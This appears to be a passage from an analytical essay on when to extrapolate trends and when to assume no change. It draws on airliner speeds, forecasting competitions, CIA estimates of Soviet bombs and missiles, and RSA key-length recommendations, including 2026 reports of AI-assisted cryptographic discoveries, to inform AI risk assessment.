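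Albright's explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results, and one successful field out of nine is weak evidence for a general rule. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) studied a different set of forecasts and also found that those about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though its data did not show why.

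A reliable trend in components also does not guarantee accurate predictions about what people will do with them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his predictions largely on exponential progress in computing. Luu, who graded the records of several futurists, puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, whereas Hines reports that Kurzweil himself claimed 78%. A gap that wide suggests that accuracy scores depend more on how predictions are worded and graded than on the forecasting method. Predictions of a measured quantity, such as speed, leave less room for argument.

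### The speed of passenger aircraft

Airliner cruising speeds had also risen steadily for a long time. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 180 knots, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 500. That is growth of 4.8% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. The table extends this trend from 1958.

| Year | No-change forecast | Trend extrapolation | Ordinary airliners |
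|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 500 knots | 575 knots | about 500 knots |
| 1976 | 500 knots | 1,150 knots | about 500 knots |
| 2000 | 500 knots | 3,500 knots | about 500 knots |

If the trend in airliner speed had continued, airliners would have been flying at six times the speed of sound by 2000. The forecast that speed would not change was almost exactly right for 42 years.

The physical limit is a steep rise in drag near the speed of sound, which is about 570 knots at cruising altitude. As an aircraft approaches that speed, shock waves form in the air around its wings. The 707 already flew close to the point where the added drag makes flying faster expensive. Faster flight was still possible, and Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 at about 1,150 knots, in line with the earlier trend.

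Supersonic airliners failed for economic reasons. At twice the speed of sound, Concorde produced less than half as much lift per unit of drag as an ordinary jet, and it carried only about 100 passengers, so it burned several times as much fuel per seat. More than a dozen airlines had taken options to buy it, but after the oil price rise of 1973, only Air France and British Airways bought it. They retired it in 2003. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. In 1973, the United States shrank the market further by banning civil supersonic flights over land, because supersonic aircraft create a loud boom along the ground beneath them.

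Most of these obstacles were known beforehand. Aerodynamicists understood the rise in drag well before 1958. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for about six months, and roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The oil price was much harder to foresee. Governments and airlines knew about the other obstacles, but many still expected supersonic travel to become normal.

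By 1967 airliners had been flying at about the same speed for nine years. A forecaster who used only the last five yearly changes, as Farmer and Lafond did in their tests, would have predicted no further increase. Only older data or the aircraft then in development gave reason to expect much faster airliners. An assessor who re-estimates a trend every year will therefore overshoot for a few years after it stops, but not for decades.

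### What forecasting competitions found

Aircraft and computers were chosen as examples because they are striking. The M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, provide a broader sample. The organisers withhold the last part of each data series, and forecasters try to predict it. The first competition had 1,001 series, mostly company and industry sales and national economic statistics. Forecasters predicted up to six years ahead for yearly data, eight quarters for quarterly data and 18 months for monthly data.

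Methods that assumed a straight-line trend typically overshot at the longer horizons, so Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested a version with a damping factor φ. If *S* is the current level of the series and *T* its current change per step, the forecast *m* steps ahead is:

*S* + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*m*) *T*

The forecast continues the trend in full when φ is 1 and includes no trend when φ is 0. For values in between, the forecast flattens out. If φ is 0.9, a forecast three steps ahead includes 2.4 steps' worth of growth, and one 12 steps ahead includes 6.5. For each series, the computer picks the φ that would have worked best on the past data.

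The next table gives the median percentage errors of three methods on the 1,001 series, all with seasonal swings removed. The no-change figures come from *The Simulacrum* (2026), a paper that compares newer methods with the competition's results, and the other figures come from Gardner and McKenzie.

| Steps ahead | No change | Linear trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
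| 3 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 11.9 |

The linear trend is at first more accurate than a forecast of no change, but it is only slightly more accurate at 12 steps ahead and less accurate at 18. The damped trend is more accurate than no change throughout. The rows do not all cover the same series, because only monthly data extend beyond eight steps.

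Medians also hide the occasional very bad forecast. At 18 steps ahead, the average error was 24.8% for the linear trend and 21.7% for the damped one. In the original competition, which set the linear method's starting values differently, the linear trend's average error was 48.3%.

Later competitions gave similar results on more data. *Framework for Comparing Accuracy of Time-Series Forecasting Methods* (Sekitani and Murakami, 2022) recalculated scores for the 100,000 series of the fourth competition. On yearly series, forecast up to six years ahead, the linear trend's errors were only 2% smaller than those of a no-change forecast, and the damped trend's were 8% smaller. On monthly series, the linear trend's errors were 1% larger than those of a no-change forecast, and the damped trend's were 7% smaller.

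*Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) describes a cruder method that did better still on the yearly series. It took logarithms of nearly all the series, so that it was forecasting growth rates, then halved each trend at every horizon and made a small correction for the latest error. By the same measures, its errors on yearly data were about 18% smaller than those of a no-change forecast. The paper's first principle for economic forecasting is to dampen trends and growth rates.

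The no-change forecast was hardest to beat on daily series, which are largely financial. Both trend methods improved on it by less than 2% there. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested pretrained AI forecasting models on US stock-index futures, five minutes to two hours ahead. None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market beat a no-change forecast. The usual explanation is that traders who foresaw a rise would buy at once, which would raise the price immediately. This does not apply to technology, because expecting a faster chip next year does not let engineers build it today.

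The competitions do not support anchoring as a general rule. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted their method to the 3,003 series of the third competition. The fitted model included some form of trend in about 99% of them and damped it in 70% or 84%, depending on how they set the starting values. A pure no-change forecast was almost never the best fit. But most of these series are sales and economic statistics, which may behave differently from a measure of technical capability. In the first competition's smaller sample of 111 series, most of the 20 yearly ones had a strong trend, and the method damped only about a fifth of them.

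### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Gardner and McKenzie interpret φ in a way that connects these results to the aircraft. If a trend has probability φ of surviving each step, and never restarts once it stops, then the expected growth is φ*T* in the first step, φ²*T* in the second, and so on. Adding these up gives the damped forecast, which is therefore an average over the dates on which the trend might end.

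The same model gives a rule for choosing between plain extrapolation and no change. Let *X* be the number of further years of growth that actually occur within a window of *h* years. In units of one year's growth, the extrapolator misses by *h* − *X* and the anchorer by *X*. The difference between their expected squared errors is *h*² − 2*h*E[*X*], so extrapolation is more accurate if the expected number of years of growth is more than half the window. Here E[*X*] is φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*. Solving for φ shows how likely a trend must be to stop each year before no change becomes the better forecast:

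| Window | Yearly chance of stopping above which no change is more accurate |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% |
| 3 years | 31% |
| 10 years | 13% |
| 33 years | 4.5% |

These figures leave out random shocks and errors in estimating the trend. A forecaster looking 33 years ahead, as Kahn and Wiener did, needs a trend with less than one chance in 20 of stopping in any given year, and few technologies can have met that standard. A much less reliable trend is good enough for a three-year forecast. Most of the evidence from 1967 therefore counts against extrapolating for decades and has little bearing on an AI risk assessment covering the next three years.

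The chance that a trend will stop is hard to estimate. One crude method is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Under this rule, a trend that has survived six years, as the AI time horizon had between 2019 and 2025, has a one in eight chance of stopping in the seventh. That is well under the three-year threshold. But the rule ignores everything except the trend's age, and in 1958 it would have given the rise in airliner speed only about a one in 24 chance of stopping.

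A trend's causes are better evidence of whether it will continue than its age is. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation depends on the forces behind the trend staying much the same. An assessor can check some of these forces in advance, starting with the cost of the next step. Each generation of computer chips made computing cheaper and attracted new buyers, whose purchases funded the next. Airliners, by contrast, became more expensive to fly with each increase in speed beyond about 500 knots, and most passengers preferred cheaper tickets. Boeing's 747, introduced in 1970, flew at about the same speed as the earlier 707 but had more than twice as many seats.

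## American estimates of the Soviet bomb and of Soviet missiles

Unlike a forecaster of airliner speeds in 1958, who could look up the cruising speeds airlines published, American intelligence analysts had to infer what weapons the Soviet Union already had before they could forecast what it would do next. They were badly wrong twice. The date they thought most probable for the first Soviet atomic bomb was almost four years too late. A decade later, they expected the Soviet Union to have well over a hundred long-range missile launchers by mid-1961, but it had four.

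### The first Soviet bomb

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA when Congress created the agency in 1947.

| Date of forecast | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
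| July 1948 to August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. According to Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, the office repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

The analysts had little information, because the secret police ran the Soviet nuclear sites and almost nothing leaked out. They relied on the pace of the American wartime programme and on an estimate of how much uranium the Soviet Union had. For the June 1947 forecast, they assumed that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor and, as a worst case, that it would progress as fast as the United States had. The Americans had taken two years and seven months to get from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first explosion, in July 1945. Adding that time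 to June 1947 gives January 1950 for the first Soviet explosion.

The dates suggest that American experience was a very good timeline for the Soviet programme, although Steury concludes that it was not a valid one. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the bomb came 978 days later, compared with 957 days in the United States. The analysts' mistake was to count from a date about five months too late.

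The later date of 1953 came mainly from a belief that the Soviet Union was short of uranium and of equipment that the West had stopped exporting. The CIA had good reason to doubt this. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which chemists use to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States made three to five tons a year. The analysts calculated that the calcium was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They discounted this evidence because the uranium reserves known from pre-war geological surveys could not have supplied such a programme. Steury writes that by 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining deposits that Western analysts did not know about.

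In July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than previously thought (Hillenkoetter, 1948). His analysts raised their forecast of the number of bombs the Soviet Union could make, but still put the most probable date of the first one at mid-1953.

American analysts also watched the wrong route to plutonium. A reactor of the kind they expected needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. In July 1949 a State Department official wrote that there was definite proof of a large heavy-water programme, which could not produce a bomb before mid-1951, but not even a low-grade rumour of suitable graphite. The analysts kept mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, partly because they could not rule out graphite. The Soviet Union had chosen graphite, as the Wilson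 Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains.

The estimators expected a Soviet bomb, whereas a forecast anchored on present capability would have predicted none. President Truman came closest to predicting none. According to War on the Rocks, he thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, while Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted 20 years. The CIA's projection was better than either, but it went wrong in a way that resembles anchoring, because the analysts counted the uranium that surveys had already found and gave too little weight to indirect signs of more.

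For short-term planning, the projection was also little better than anchoring. In July 1948 the most probable date was five years away, so an official who planned around it would not have prepared for a Soviet bomb within a three-year assessment window. The earliest date was inside the window, but it seems to have been forgotten. Houghton writes in a dissertation on the failure that American leaders and scientists had settled on 1953 as the earliest probable date. After the test, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest date. The committee's chairman responded by reading out the most probable date.

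### What followed the test

The United States learned of the explosion because it had prepared to detect one before its analysts expected a Soviet test. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests. An interim network was running by spring 1949, so the lead time, from decision to effect, was about a year and a half. On 3 September an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters. The debris triggered the network's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes. If officials had waited for the Soviet Union to demonstrate a bomb before they began building the network, it would not have been there to detect this test.

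Burr calls the loss of the American monopoly decisive for US diplomacy and military policy. The loss was one reason for NSC 68, an April 1950 government paper that called for a massive increase in military spending. Its influence is hard to separate from that of the Korean War, because Truman approved the paper's conclusions only after the war had begun. Burr adds that the bomb made Stalin more willing to support the North Korean invasion that started the war. The CIA dissolved its Office of Reports and Estimates later in 1950, and Steury says critics cited the office's misjudgment of the Soviet bomb more than any other single failure.

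None of this shows what an accurate forecast would have changed. The Soviet Union would still have had the bomb on the same day, though the US government might have begun its military build-up sooner.

Analysts soon began to overestimate Soviet capabilities instead. In October 1949 air force intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States. Burr writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953.

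### Five hundred missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In December the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first ten missiles ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year after the first ten and 500 two or at most three years after them, between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

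The analysts chose the number 500 first and then asked whether the Soviet economy could support it. They assumed that factories would take 10 to 14 months to raise output from six or seven missiles a month to about 40. They estimated the cost of several ways of basing the force, from 50 missile trains to underground launch sites, at $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, and concluded that any of these was "well within Soviet economic capabilities". They acknowledged that their figures were arbitrary, and that they had no evidence of a Soviet plan for such a programme and no direct evidence of preparations for mass production.

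Most of these admissions were in the body of the document, but the CIA also circulated the conclusions on their own. One conclusion was that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" force, defined as 500 missiles, as rapidly as possible. Another was that it could have 500 within three years. A footnote in the conclusions called the figure of 500 arbitrary, but a reader who combined the two statements would still have a forecast of 500 missiles.

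The agencies moved their date for 500 Soviet missiles to 1961 or 1962 in a later estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958), which the State Department has since published. They added in a footnote that the numbers measured productive capacity, not probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles.

The figure of 500 ICBMs may have come from an earlier scare. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the episode, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan about the supposed "bomber gap". In 1955 American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air display. Air force analysts assumed that this was half the fleet, and official estimates soon projected 500 long-range bombers, roughly the number that American studies suggested a Soviet attack would need. CIA economists then noticed that the bombers' tail numbers ran in batches of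 five, not ten as the air force had assumed, so production was about half the air force's estimate. According to Kaplan, when the bomber forecast collapsed, air force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. The CIA described the number as arbitrary, which is consistent with Kaplan's account but does not prove it.

### What the satellites found

By early 1960 American estimates considered what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do, as Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, approved that February, the intelligence agencies calculated that a force able to cripple American bomber bases and exposed missile sites in mid-1961 would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers. Only a crash programme could produce that many, and they saw no sign of one. Soviet engineers had carried out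 25 test flights by August 1959, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of outside experts had expected by then. The agencies therefore settled on an estimate of 140 to 200 missiles on launchers for mid-1961.

This was still an inference about what the Soviet Union wanted. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, completed that August, the agencies acknowledged that they could not positively identify any operational site. They nevertheless offered three possible programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were overestimating the force because they dismissed negative evidence as insufficient.

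Failing to find something is stronger evidence that it isn't there when more of the area has been searched. Suppose the Soviet Union had 96 launchers in 12 complexes, scattered at random over the likely areas. With a tenth of those areas photographed, the chance of seeing no complex would be 0.9^12, or 28%. With half photographed, it would be 0.5^12, or about one in 4,000.

In August 1960, the first successful American reconnaissance satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than 24 U-2 spy plane flights had produced. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain missile sites. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, had also told the CIA that Khrushchev's talk of a huge missile force was a bluff. The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long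 Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

The table combines the published estimates with figures from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and from a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint. The actual numbers come from later analysis of the Soviet programme.

| Estimate | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, agreed range | 140–200 | 350–450 |
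| February 1960, air force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, army and navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, air force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, air force | 50 | 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

In February 1960, American agencies believed the Soviet Union had about ten missiles ready. A forecast that this number would stay the same would have been far more accurate for mid-1961 than the agencies' agreed range, which was 35 to 50 times too high. For mid-1963, the no-change forecast would have been nine times too low, while the agreed range was four to five times too high. Assuming no change worked for about a year and a half, until the Soviet Union began to deploy a better missile.

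### Spending, and how far the estimates drove it

The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959. Bird and Bird conclude that it was ahead of the Soviet Union by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. They write that after the Soviet successes of 1957, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By mid-1961 it had also spent about $2.4 billion on missile defence, according to *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), by the Pentagon's research and engineering office. That is within the CIA's estimated cost range for the whole Soviet force of 500 missiles, which did not exist. Some of the research would have gone ahead anyway, since the Soviet Union did eventually build the missiles.

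On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile bases, and two weeks later a summit meeting in Paris collapsed over the incident.

Historians disagree about how much the estimates mattered. In Kaplan's account, people used them to argue for what they already wanted. A high figure helped the air force claim a larger share of the budget, and Democrats used it to attack President Eisenhower. An executive at the company that made the Atlas missile told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Bird and Bird judge the estimates less harshly and think they had more influence. They call the early figures reasonable, though wrong, and say the September 1961 estimate provided the first basis in over seven years for rethinking weapons purchases. It also exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a crisis over Berlin.

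Events after September 1961 mostly support Kaplan. In October President Kennedy listed a 14% increase in the defence budget among his government's actions that year, according to a history excerpted by Weapons and Warfare. He did not reverse the build-up when the gap disappeared, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If the estimates had been the main cause of the spending, the correction should have reduced it. However, Kennedy was also dealing with the Berlin crisis, and the Soviet force was about to grow.

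### From capability to deployment

The missile estimates were more wrong about deployment than about capability. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM and had the industry to make more. In September 1961 the CIA's acting director explained to the White House that Soviet leaders had "deliberately elected to deploy only a small force" although they could have deployed many more missiles (Cabell, 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*). Their first ICBM was powerful but cumbersome. Crews could not keep it fuelled for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. The leaders preferred to wait for a smaller missile already in development.

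An assessment that goes straight from "they could build 500" to "prepare for 500" leaves out that choice. The analysts' footnotes did not fix this, because readers needed a number to plan with and the 1957 and 1958 documents gave only the capacity figure. A separate estimate of deployment, even a very uncertain one, would have made clear that nobody had yet found a launch site outside the test range.

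The September 1961 estimate did this well. The agencies calculated their high figure by starting with 25 existing launchers, then adding eight complexes of eight launchers that might be under construction and four more complexes that might be started by the end of the year. The total was 121, which they rounded to 125. Their low figure, 74, started with ten launchers and added eight complexes. A site took roughly 18 months to build, so any launcher ready by mid-1963 would have to be under construction fairly soon. The actual number, 91, fell inside the range, while a forecast that assumed no new launchers would have been far too low.

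Assessors of AI risk must similarly go from what a system can do to an estimate of how many people will use it for harm. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet government alone decided how many missiles to deploy, while many separate criminals and states decide whether to use AI. A single decision is therefore less likely to make a forecast of AI misuse wrong by a factor of 40. Misuse also doesn't require launch sites that take 18 months to build, so assessors may see far fewer preparations.

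## Encryption standards, which plan for attacks not yet demonstrated

An intelligence service that can read a rival's messages hides the fact, because the rival would otherwise change its codes. The people who set encryption standards therefore cannot assume that the best published attack is the best in existence. The encryption they choose also has to last for years, so they have long planned for attacks that nobody has demonstrated.

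Much of the encryption on the internet depends on a calculation that is much easier to do than to reverse. In RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, each user picks two large secret prime numbers and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but it takes vastly longer to factor the product, or recover the primes from it. The key length is the size of the product in binary digits, or bits. A 2,048-bit key, a common size today, has 617 decimal digits. Longer keys are harder to break but slower to use.

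### The 1977 challenge

In August 1977 Scientific American printed an encrypted message and the 129-digit (426-bit) number, now called RSA-129, that had to be factored to read it. RSA's inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read the message. Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 about 600 volunteers with some 1,600 computers factored RSA-129 after roughly eight months of work.

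The inventors' 1978 paper on RSA was much closer. Its formula for a faster method gives about 23,000 years for 129 digits on a machine that performs a million steps a second. The volunteers used roughly 5,000 years of such a machine's time, though the agreement is partly luck because the two units of work are not quite the same. The better method had cut the estimate by a factor of more than a trillion before anyone built a faster computer.

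In 1978, factoring a difficult number of about 50 digits was near the limit of what anyone could do. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman nevertheless recommended 200-digit numbers for RSA encryption, to leave a margin for future developments. Nobody publicly factored an RSA number of that size until 2005.

### How a recommended key length extrapolates

Arjen Lenstra, one of the leaders of the 1994 effort, and Eric Verheul turned this margin into a calculation in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They arrived at a length for 2010 in four steps:

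1. Choose a level of protection that people once accepted. DES, a US standard cipher with a 56-bit key, was good enough for commercial use in 1982, when breaking it would have taken about 500,000 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is a year's work for a computer that performs a million instructions a second.
2. Extrapolate the attackers' resources. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months and that budgets double every ten years. The 28 years to 2010 contain 18.7 doublings of the first kind and 2.8 of the second. The acceptable level rises to 500,000 × 2^21.5, or about 1.45 trillion MIPS-years.
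3. Extrapolate the attackers' mathematics. Factoring methods were assumed to become twice as effective every 18 months, which makes them about 160 times as effective in 2010 as in 1999. By the methods of 1999, the key must therefore take about 230 trillion MIPS-years to break.
4. Convert the work into a length. The work of factoring a number *n* grows roughly as e^(1.923 (ln *n*)^(1/3) (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)). A 512-bit number took about 10,000 MIPS-years in 1999, so the key has to be 23 billion times harder than that. The shortest such key has 1,369 bits.

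Without the third step, the recommendation would have been about 1,140 bits, so some 230 bits of it guarded against mathematics that nobody had yet discovered. That allowance now looks generous, at least judging by publicly known results, because the team that set the 2020 record used the same basic method as the 1999 team.

### The records against the recommendations

The 2020 factoring record was an 829-bit number. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), factoring it took about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines. The record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number with the help of AI coding agents. Later that month, another effort using AI coding agents reached 896 bits.

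These advances needed no mathematical breakthrough. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, said that 862 bits should take roughly three times as much computation as 829 and was "certainly feasible". Lu ran the calculation on spare processors and estimated its market price at about $400,000.

The table compares three ways of choosing a key length. The no-change column shows the public record when the choice was made, and the trend column extends that record at the average yearly gain since the previous record listed. RSA's inventors recommended the length in the first row. The other recommended lengths come from Lenstra and Verheul's formula, which circulated in draft in 1999.

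| Chosen in | To last until | No change | Trend in records | Recommended length | Record by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1994 | about 165 bits | – | 663 bits | 426 bits |
| 1999 | 2009 | 512 bits | 680 bits | 1,323 bits | 768 bits |
| 2009 | 2020 | 768 bits | 1,020 bits | 1,881 bits | 829 bits |
| 2020 | 2026 | 829 bits | 870 bits | 2,236 bits | 896 bits |

A key is safe from public attacks only while it is longer than the record, the longest key publicly broken so far. In every period, a key chosen to be just longer than the record would have been breakable by the end, while keys of the recommended length were still safe.

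Plain extrapolation was the more accurate forecast in two of the three periods where both rules apply. In those two periods, however, it fell short of the record, so a key of the forecast length would have failed. Such a key would have protected users only from 2009 to 2020, when progress slowed and extrapolation was the less accurate forecast. The most accurate forecast of an attack is therefore a poor choice of key length. The recommended keys stayed safe because they included a large margin above the trend.

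The margin slowed decryption, since a key twice as long takes several times as much computing to use. The margin may also have been larger than necessary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new government signatures after 2013, and nobody has publicly factored a number of that size since. But under the formula in the fourth step, factoring a 1,024-bit number is about 78 times as hard as factoring an 862-bit one, and would cost roughly $31 million at Lu's price. A government could afford that and would have no reason to announce it. Breaking a 2,048-bit key is about 90 billion times as hard as factoring Lu's number, so the 2026 records alone don't threaten keys of that size.

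### Replacing encryption before a quantum computer can break it

In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly enough to break RSA encryption. The quantum computers built so far are far too small to do this. NIST nevertheless asked cryptographers in 2016 to propose replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and published its first three standards in 2024. It would have had no reason to start if it had considered only demonstrated attacks.

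The estimated size of the machine required has also fallen. In 2019, Gidney and a colleague estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take eight hours on a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits. The reduction came entirely from better methods, so an assessor who watched only the hardware would have missed it.

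Standards bodies started early because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a suitable machine exists. According to the mathematician Michele Mosca's inequality, if data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years and a capable quantum computer arrives in *z* years, data is at risk whenever *x* + *y* > *z*. For example, if medical records must stay private for 15 years, replacement takes eight years and the machine arrives in 20, an attacker who records data sent between the fifth and eighth years will be able to read it while it should still be secret. An assessment limited to what attackers can decrypt this year would leave out this risk.

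Governments have set deadlines on this basis. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, cites the risk that traffic recorded now could be decrypted later. It requires the most important federal systems, other than national security systems, to adopt post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, by the end of 2031. The previous target was 2035, according to *Trump Quantum Orders Set 2031 Deadline, Cite 'Harvest Now' Threat* (Kim, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

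In 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director estimated that moving priority federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption would cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That estimate excludes national security systems and predates the shorter deadlines. If no quantum computer ever became able to break current encryption, much of this spending would look unnecessary. By December 2026, however, governments had another reason for it.

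### The December 2026 announcement

The first public signs came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results that researchers had obtained with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so an assessor who counted only published results would have concluded that AI had not weakened deployed encryption.

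On 2 December the US National Security Agency and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies are bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

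The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so nobody outside them can tell whether a reassuring assessment made in July was already wrong or became wrong later.

American and British officials agreed about the immediate danger but differed on timing. The NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move. Its guidance told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST (2026) urged all organisations to speed up and cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. The NCSC kept its timetable. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able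 to exploit it, but he said the deadlines "aren't optional" and that the chance that quantum computers might never arrive was no longer an excuse for missing them.

Neither the governments nor the companies have named the affected algorithms, and Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involves quantum computers. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the threat covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that without solid information people are panicking, which is an expensive way to make major upgrades. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak.

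His objection is serious, because outsiders are being asked to spend money based on a demonstration they cannot inspect. But they would have had to make most of these changes anyway. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Engineers installed it to defend against quantum computers, but it also protects against these weaknesses. That was partly luck, since AI could have found a flaw in the new encryption instead.

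### Why encryption is easier to forecast than misuse

Progress in factoring is unusually easy to measure because anyone can check a claimed record by multiplying two numbers, and an 896-bit record is clearly larger than an 862-bit one. Other cryptographic results vary more. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts the HAWK attack, which anyone could verify by running the code, with the AES result, a subtler speed-up that is harder to check. An AI system's score on a hacking test is even harder to interpret, as GPT-4 Turbo's results with and without better scaffolding showed.

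Cryptographers can also calculate how much harder the next target is. They knew roughly how much computation it would take to factor an 862-bit number before anyone had done it, whereas AI assessors have no comparable formula for the time horizon. The step from capability to harm is also shorter in cryptography, because an attacker who has a key can read the messages it protects.

The greatest advantage in encryption is probably that defenders can easily add a safety margin. Someone unsure whether attackers will be able to break 900-bit or 1,300-bit keys can use 2,048-bit keys, which cover both cases. Defenders against AI-assisted fraud or intrusion have no single number to increase, so they cannot make up for a poor forecast as easily.

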